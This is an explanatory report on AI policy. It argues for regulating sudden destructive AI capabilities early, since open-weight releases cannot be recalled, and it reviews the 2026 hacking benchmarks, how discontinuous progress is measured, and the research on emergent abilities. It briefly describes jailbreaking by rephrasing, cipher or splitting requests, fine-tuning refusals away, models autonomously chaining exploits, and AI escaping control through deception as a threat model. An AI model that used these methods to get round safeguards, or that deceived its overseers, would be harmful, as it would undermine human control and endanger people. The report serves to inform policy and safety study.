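# Sudden destructive capability in AI and the irreversibility of release

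## Background: model weights, release, and the argument for early rules

In AI policy debates, "sudden destructive capability" is the possibility that an AI model goes, with little warning, from helping people with their work to being able to do large-scale damage. It usually comes up together with the irreversibility of release, which means that nobody can recover every copy of a model after a developer has published it or a thief has copied it. Many researchers conclude from these two ideas that governments need rules before anyone has observed the dangerous capability.

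*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, is an early full version of this reasoning. It describes three problems with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop a model already in use from causing harm, and models spread quickly. All three problems depend on what a model physically is and how people obtain one.

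### Models and their weights

The models are neural networks, programs that pass information through layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the model processes examples of text, images or computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so anyone who has the file of weights and computers powerful enough to run it has a working copy of the model.

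The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of that. In March 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

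Running a finished model also costs far less than building one, although the largest models still need data-centre hardware. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

A model's abilities depend on how it is used as well as on its weights. The same weights give better results when a user asks for step-by-step reasoning, or connects the model to a search engine, a calculator, or software that lets it plan and act (developers call this scaffolding). A model's abilities can therefore grow after release without further training, and the developer's earlier tests may have missed the new abilities.

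### Safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm, or to stop the model from causing harm by itself. Developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. They also use filters to block dangerous questions and answers, watch for suspicious use, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. The filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's side, so they work only while users have to go through the developer's service.

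Users sometimes get past all of these safeguards by rephrasing a forbidden request, putting it in cipher, or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. This is called jailbreaking. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A model's safeguards can be separate from the model itself. According to Anthropic, its June 2026 products Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public. When a user asks it for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This handover happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic concedes that it catches some harmless requests. Mythos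 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept the same split for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone could have run the model without the handover.

### Open-weight and closed models

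The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access, if at all, through its own service. Closed models differ in how much access they allow. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo in any form. Midjourney's image generator works only through the company's own application. Programmers can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 from their own software. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5.

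An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights are what matter for questions of danger. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

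Open release lets a team without hundreds of millions of dollars adapt a strong model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on its own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone. It also lets independent researchers study the model's internals and look for flaws. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Anderljung and colleagues write that open release can be an important public good, though they favour tighter handling of the most capable models.

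A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model. Downloaders can fine-tune away the trained refusals and run it without filters or monitoring. The developer cannot ban them, make them install a fix, or recall the file; open-weight models, as Özcan and colleagues put it, have "no undo button". Developers can also lose control of a model they meant to restrict. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

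### Assistive and destructive capabilities

An assistive model helps a person who still does the hard parts. A destructive capability lets a user, or the model itself, cause large-scale damage. Anderljung and colleagues give three examples: enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, hacking with catastrophic effects, and escaping human control through deception, which needs no malicious user.

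The same ability can serve both repair and attack, and software vulnerabilities are the clearest case. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an outsider make a program misbehave. Both defenders and attackers have to find it before they can act on it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for tight security and runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched it, but a criminal with the same model could have found the flaw and kept it secret.

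Finding a flaw is only an early step toward an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two later steps. The first is turning the flaw into an "exploit primitive", roughly a dependable trick such as reading memory that should be off limits. The second is combining several primitives into a complete attack chain, the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to do damage. The Anthropic researchers were most concerned that Mythos Preview could do both. It found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, and combined them on its own to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine.

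A model that only points to a suspicious line of code is assistive, since the attacker still has to build the attack. A model that produces a working exploit chain for someone who could never have built one has a destructive capability, provided the targets are important enough for the damage to be large. Many capabilities fall between these two. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, in which the attacker automated 80 to 90% of the effort and people stepped in only at critical decisions.

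This distinction does not depend on the user's intentions. Security teams routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and they may want the whole chain as much as a criminal does, so a developer that blocks the ability for everyone also blocks it for defenders. Only a developer that keeps its model closed can give some users more access than others, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a programme that gives vetted organisations "dual-use capabilities" with fewer safeguards. The company expanded the programme to three tiers of access in October 2026.

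### Capability, tendency and harm

When people disagree about how dangerous a model is, they are often talking about different things: what it can do, what it tends to do, or what harm results in the world.

Capability means the tasks a model can perform, and how well, under specific conditions. Tendency (technically, propensity) means what the model does with its abilities in practice, and an "aligned" model tends to use them as people intend. Harm is actual loss or injury, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a model may be able to construct the Linux kernel attack described earlier but refuse whenever somebody asks. Or it may comply, and the attack may fail because the server's owner has already installed the patch.

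Fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies without much affecting its abilities. Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, wrote in a statement for the US Senate that removing the protections on Meta's Llama 2 had taken little effort and a few hundred dollars. On this view, intellectual ability can serve any goal, good or bad.

Companies' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is useful for regulation because it is easier to evaluate. There is no settled method for estimating real-world damage from a test score, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. The score itself may be too high if the model's training data happened to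 include the test questions, or too low if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do or if it gets stuck at a point where a human accomplice could easily have helped.

### The argument for early rules

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises:

1. A destructive capability may arrive with little warning.
2. Once a developer has released a model with that capability, or somebody has copied it, nobody can withdraw it.
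3. Making and enforcing rules takes longer than the warning allows.
4. The possible harm is large enough to justify the cost of acting early.

Therefore, rules should be in place before anyone observes the capability.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can appear with little warning. They point to specific skills that improved quite suddenly while overall performance rose smoothly, and to abilities that users discovered only after release. They therefore want rules to cover models that *could* have dangerous abilities, since many of their proposed practices have to begin before anyone knows whether a given model has them. If there were always signs of such abilities years ahead, governments could wait for those signs before legislating.

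A late response is worse when a release cannot be reversed, because copies of the model remain in circulation. If a developer could recall every copy, a mistaken release would do harm only until the recall, and rules could wait until after the first incident.

The premise about lawmaking is that governments need more time to make and enforce a rule than the warning period gives them. The warning period runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous ability until people beyond the developer's control have it. Lawmaking time runs from a government's decision to act until it enforces the rule. If the warning period is six months and lawmaking takes two years, to use invented figures, a government that starts at the first sign will enforce its rule eighteen months after the ability has spread. "Little warning" in the first premise therefore means little compared with lawmaking time, and whether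 a year is enough depends on the legislature. If governments could write and enforce rules within the warning period, they would not need to do it before the first sign.

Acting early also has risks, so the case for it depends on how large the harm could be. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Özcan and colleagues think that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued that AI companies do not wait for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before scaling up their systems, so the people setting tripwires (levels of ability that trigger agreed precautions) should not wait for one either. If the worst plausible damage were modest, however, it could be better to accept it and regulate afterwards.

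The argument for early rules doesn't settle what the rules should require or how early they should apply. Anderljung and colleagues consider options ranging from a duty to register and report on large projects to a licence for deploying, or even developing, a frontier model. A heavier rule has to prevent more harm to be justified. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* observes that the first wave of policy, including the EU's AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump has since rescinded, focused on checking models before deployment. It argues for intervening even earlier. One reason to do so is that a thief can take a model's weights before its developer has released anything.

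## What counts as a sudden jump, tested on the hacking models of spring 2026

The argument for early rules starts from the premise that a destructive capability may arrive with little warning. People who accept this usually call the arrival "sudden", a word that covers at least four different events:

1. Discontinuity: a new model lands well above the trend of earlier models.
2. Fast growth: each model lands on the trend, but the trend is so steep that abilities multiply within a year.
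3. Threshold crossing: the trend is smooth and perhaps not even steep, but at some point models become able to do something that matters, such as finishing an attack that earlier models left half done.
4. Surprise: the ability is news to people who were not following the field or had no access to the model.

Each of these can happen without the others. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts it among the clearest discontinuities on record. But Isambard Kingdom Brunel built it over several years in full view on the bank of the Thames. Its holds were apparently never filled, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Long-distance telecommunications grew enormously between 1840 and 2015 without a single large jump. The ratings of the best chess programs also rose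 without large jumps from 1984 to 2018, and during that time the programs overtook the human world champion. A company working in secret can surprise the public with a model whose arrival its own staff had predicted to the month.

Each kind of sudden jump poses a different problem for a legislature. A discontinuity can't be predicted from the earlier trend. Fast growth is easy to forecast, but legislators have only months to act on the forecast. Before a threshold crossing, anyone can see the trend, but it is hard to know where on it the danger begins. Surprise depends partly on who has access to the models, so a government can reduce it by seeing them earlier, even if it passes laws no faster.

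### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which it came early:

years early = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

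Suppose records had been rising by 2 units a year, and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so it came 95 years early. If earlier growth was exponential, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out, which is a matter of judgement. The researchers examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, ship sizes and the temperatures at which materials superconduct. Of these, 20 had at least one jump of 10 years or more, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The most famous of the large, robust jumps came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly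 half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

Those proportions are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, jumped by even ten years' progress. The image recognition trend was examined around AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the current wave of neural networks, but there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

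The size of a jump also depends on what you measure and which curve you fit to past data. As a way to send a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the past trend. But it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. The hyperbola fits the Royal Navy's ships of the period rather better.

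Smooth progress on one measure can be a jump on another. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range year by year. When one had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record liner, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. Grace points out that careful observers could have predicted the similar jump of 1957. A ballistic missile has to fly at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent, so anybody comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have seen that the first intercontinental missile would be far faster than any bomber.

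### Yudkowsky and Christiano on abrupt and continuous progress

The best-known argument over whether AI will behave like this took place in late 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about advanced AI since the early 2000s. Christiano had helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. Both expected AI to transform the world and thought this could go very badly, but they disagreed about whether the most powerful systems would arrive in a jump or after a visible series of slightly weaker ones.

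In 2018, Christiano gave the continuous view a testable form by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that if an AI that does a job well is very valuable, one that does it rather badly is valuable too, so somebody will have built and sold the worse one first. On this view, big jumps happen mainly where few people were trying, so they are less likely in AI, where companies are trying very hard.

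Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, but chimpanzees have not built even part of a Moon rocket. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. He also expected regulation and slow-moving industries to keep AI's effects out of the economic figures until very late, so output might give no warning. He distrusted smooth curves because they are easy to find afterwards, when people know what to plot. Christiano replied that the human case is a poor guide because evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to build technology, whereas companies constantly select AI systems for usefulness.

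Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would soon separate their views. They did both estimate the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of two, and it bears more on how fast AI improves than on whether it jumps.

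The dispute matters less for the timing of regulation than one might expect. World output now takes more than twenty years to double. In Christiano's "slow" scenario it doubles in four, which would be the fastest economic change in history, and a law that took two years to pass would take up half of that period.

### How far above trend was Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders, is a good test case because several outside groups measured it. One was the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

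AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. These tasks test skills in isolation, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps across several machines. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

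Older results on the same range allow a rough version of AI Impacts' calculation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released over eighteen months, from OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024, which completed 1.7 steps, to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which completed 16. That is a gain of about 0.8 steps a month. At that rate, Mythos Preview's six extra steps would take seven or eight months. It came two months after Opus 4.6, so it was five or six months early. This estimate is crude because the trend line uses only two models and some steps are much harder than others.

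Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a more careful estimate in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

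Much of the lead comes from tests that were hard enough to tell the best models apart. On several older ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, which led some people to conclude that the two were equally good. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, set a much harder test. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs. The models received the official repair for each flaw, so they knew where to look, but they had to build an attack with V8's normal defences switched on. Automatic checks recorded how far each model got. These are the numbers of flaws, out of 41, on which four of the models reached each stage in the main test:

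| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the lower stages, Mythos Preview was better than the other models, but not by a wide margin. Its lead grew much larger at the sandbox, a barrier that confines a faulty web page to its own patch of memory. Anyone who recorded only the last stage would have seen zeros for the other models and 18 for Mythos Preview. Researchers argue over whether "emergent" abilities are real partly because measuring only the last stage can hide progress on earlier ones. In a second variant, the researchers nudged the models when they stalled or ran short of turns. Counting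 both variants, Cheng and colleagues put Mythos Preview's total at 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached the last stage on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding software.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a broader set of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8. Each model had two hours per flaw, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 15.

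That tenfold difference exaggerates the jump, because it compares two models from one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which AISI already had for comparison in April, produced 54, so the best result from any company rose about threefold. GPT-5.5 then produced 120. These results seem to fit Christiano's picture, in which a weaker version comes first, better than the comparison with Opus 4.6 does. On a third test, Mythos Preview's lead was smaller still. In simulated attacks on 12 "smart contracts", programs that hold cryptocurrency, it stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model, according to Cheng and colleagues.

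Older models may also have been capable of more than they showed. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and it often stopped early after deciding that the flaw couldn't be exploited. But stopping early can't be the whole reason older models produced fewer exploits than Mythos Preview. When the researchers allowed six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 produced nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones well after two hours.

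The evidence supports a discontinuity of a few months to a year in building exploits. Epoch's central estimate of seven months is a reasonable working figure for that skill, but not for hacking as a whole.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The case for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had published. That number was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

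But spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

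Curl, a data transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices, was a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that it was any more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch took this as a sign that those tools had already found what Mythos Preview could find.

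*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would repair 22 security flaws, one serious enough to bring the release forward. Unless all 22 came from code written since the spring, Mythos Preview missed some of them. The curl result therefore suggests that the model was not much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, rather than that few flaws were left to find.

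However, there is some evidence of progress. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often achieved as much for less money. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and in judging better which flaws were serious. Both save human experts a lot of work, but they improve on something models could already do.

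### Growth before and after April 2026

AI hacking ability was already growing very fast before Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures it by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. Within a fixed computing budget, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

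In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the newer rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the older rate. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

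The case shows fast growth regardless of how one judges Mythos Preview, and a government relying on the November figure would have been badly wrong within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AI Impacts' ten-year bar for a jump is not useful at this speed. Ten years of doubling every 4.7 months would multiply the length of tasks that models can complete by nearly 50 million, and no model will do that in a single step. A jump of seven months' progress would be negligible in bridge building, but here it multiplies task length by 2.8 and leaves a legislature seven months less than it expected to have.

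It is still unclear whether the spring brought a single jump or the start of a steeper trend. In AI Impacts' survey, the two often went together. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Anthropic looked for a similar acceleration in its own models, using an index of general ability. The system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's safety tests, estimates that recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one splits the record. The company credits the speed-up to specific advances by human researchers, not to AI doing the research, but has not published the details of those advances.

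Results from Anthropic's next models fit a single jump better. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In the security company Irregular's test of start-to-finish attacks, it completed 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Two models in four months are too few to settle the question.

### Thresholds crossed on undefended networks

The clearest threshold in the record is the step from getting partway through a network attack to finishing it. In February 2026, no model had completed AISI's range The Last Ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each went on to complete it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. That later version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the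 office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment.

The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name. AISI observes that notable jumps can happen without a new release. A rule that required testing only when a company launches a new model could therefore have missed the jump between these two.

It is harder to judge what these thresholds mean outside the laboratory. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network. They have no security staff, none of the software that companies use to detect intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI was working on adding these features but had not done so by July 2026. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the owner, who can then lock the attacker out. A model that succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 on an unmonitored range could therefore succeed far less often on a monitored network. The ranges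 also don't test how quickly defenders using the same kind of model would respond. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access.

Standard technical defences stopped most of the attacks in the exploit tests. When Wang and colleagues repeated Mythos Preview's 157 successful attacks with these defences switched on, 45 still worked. For GPT-5.5, 21 of 120 still worked, and for Opus 4.6, an older model, none of 15 did. The tests included no human defenders, and most real companies have at least some.

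Mythos Preview therefore crossed a threshold that matters for badly protected organisations, of which there are many. It is still unclear whether it crossed one for a well-run bank or power company. Crossing that threshold would matter more for the large-scale damage that early regulation aims to prevent.

### Who was surprised

The public learned of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The ability was therefore in daily use for six weeks while most governments and security teams knew nothing about it. After the announcement, only just over 40 organisations got access at first. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's security testing, gave the lack of warning as a reason for going public. "The security industry needs to understand that these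 capabilities may come soon," he said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

People who had followed AISI's figures had more warning than the general public. They could have predicted that some model would soon finish The Last Ones, though they probably would not have expected it as early as April.

The gap between private and public models did not close afterwards. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and other work but which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The model could surprise outsiders without a great jump in capability, because they had no way of knowing it existed until the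 company chose to disclose it.

By November the gap was apparently much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources and reported that both companies held models far more powerful than any they had released. Mills gives no measurements, so we can't tell how many months ahead the models were or whether they had departed from the earlier trend. But there is public evidence that the private models are very strong, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Mills also attributes several of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In those cases the public had no warning, because the damage came before the announcement.

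Earlier access would help governments with some of this, but insiders were surprised too. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at the two companies. Anthropic admitted in August that it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An inspector working inside the company would have known about the model months before the public, but would have had to judge it with the same tests.

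## Do abilities appear abruptly as models grow?

A company that trains a frontier model usually has smaller or older models to compare it with. If abilities grew steadily with size, even very quickly, that comparison would give the company some warning of what the new model could do. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether abilities grow this way.

They agree that one quantity is highly predictable. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pre-training it learns to predict the next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Loss falls smoothly as developers add weights (also called parameters), training data and computation. Researchers call the formulas for this fall scaling laws. The most widely used one, according to Lourie,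 Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has this form:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. Researchers fit the other constants to results from smaller models. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

### The claims of 2022

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular skill can behave differently from the average. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to the weather, which varies far more from day to day than from one season's average to the next. One of their examples was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. The Anthropic researchers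 warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) supplied the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay close to chance until models reach a certain size, then climb well above chance. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 began to score above chance at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training calculations, and Google's LaMDA did so at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ calculations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

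### The argument that scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the smooth fall in loss. If a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with size, then p, the probability that it gets a token right, rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes are independent of one another, then

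accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of five tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Answers entirely right (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of mistakes per answer falls steadily, by half a mistake with each row, but exact-match accuracy rises by 5 percentage points in the first step and 26 in the last. A small test makes the curve look even sharper. A model with p = 0.3 would answer 0.24% of questions correctly, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem unable to add at all.

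Schaeffer and colleagues concede that mistakes are not really independent, so they checked the idea on real models. They gave two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing, the improvement was gradual. A larger set of questions showed that even the smallest model scored above chance.

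Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases came from two scoring methods, exact matching and a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a near miss. The jumps disappeared for LaMDA, whose outputs were available, when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model assigns are from the truth.

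Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in small image networks, where nobody had reported any. The average error of networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network labelled every character in a series correctly.

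These experiments show that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that it created every jump on record. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went beyond the evidence in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, when he suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so exact matching is the correct way to mark it for anyone who needs the answer, and the jump in usefulness is real.

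### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation in 2022. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat, and agreed that harsh marking might hide progress. But this did not explain why the scores rose when they did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the subject, lists four tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit: modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, translation between French and English, and transcription from the phonetic alphabet.

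The most systematic evidence of this kind comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, they also tried two measures that give partial credit, including the Brier score, and performance still improved sharply at that threshold.

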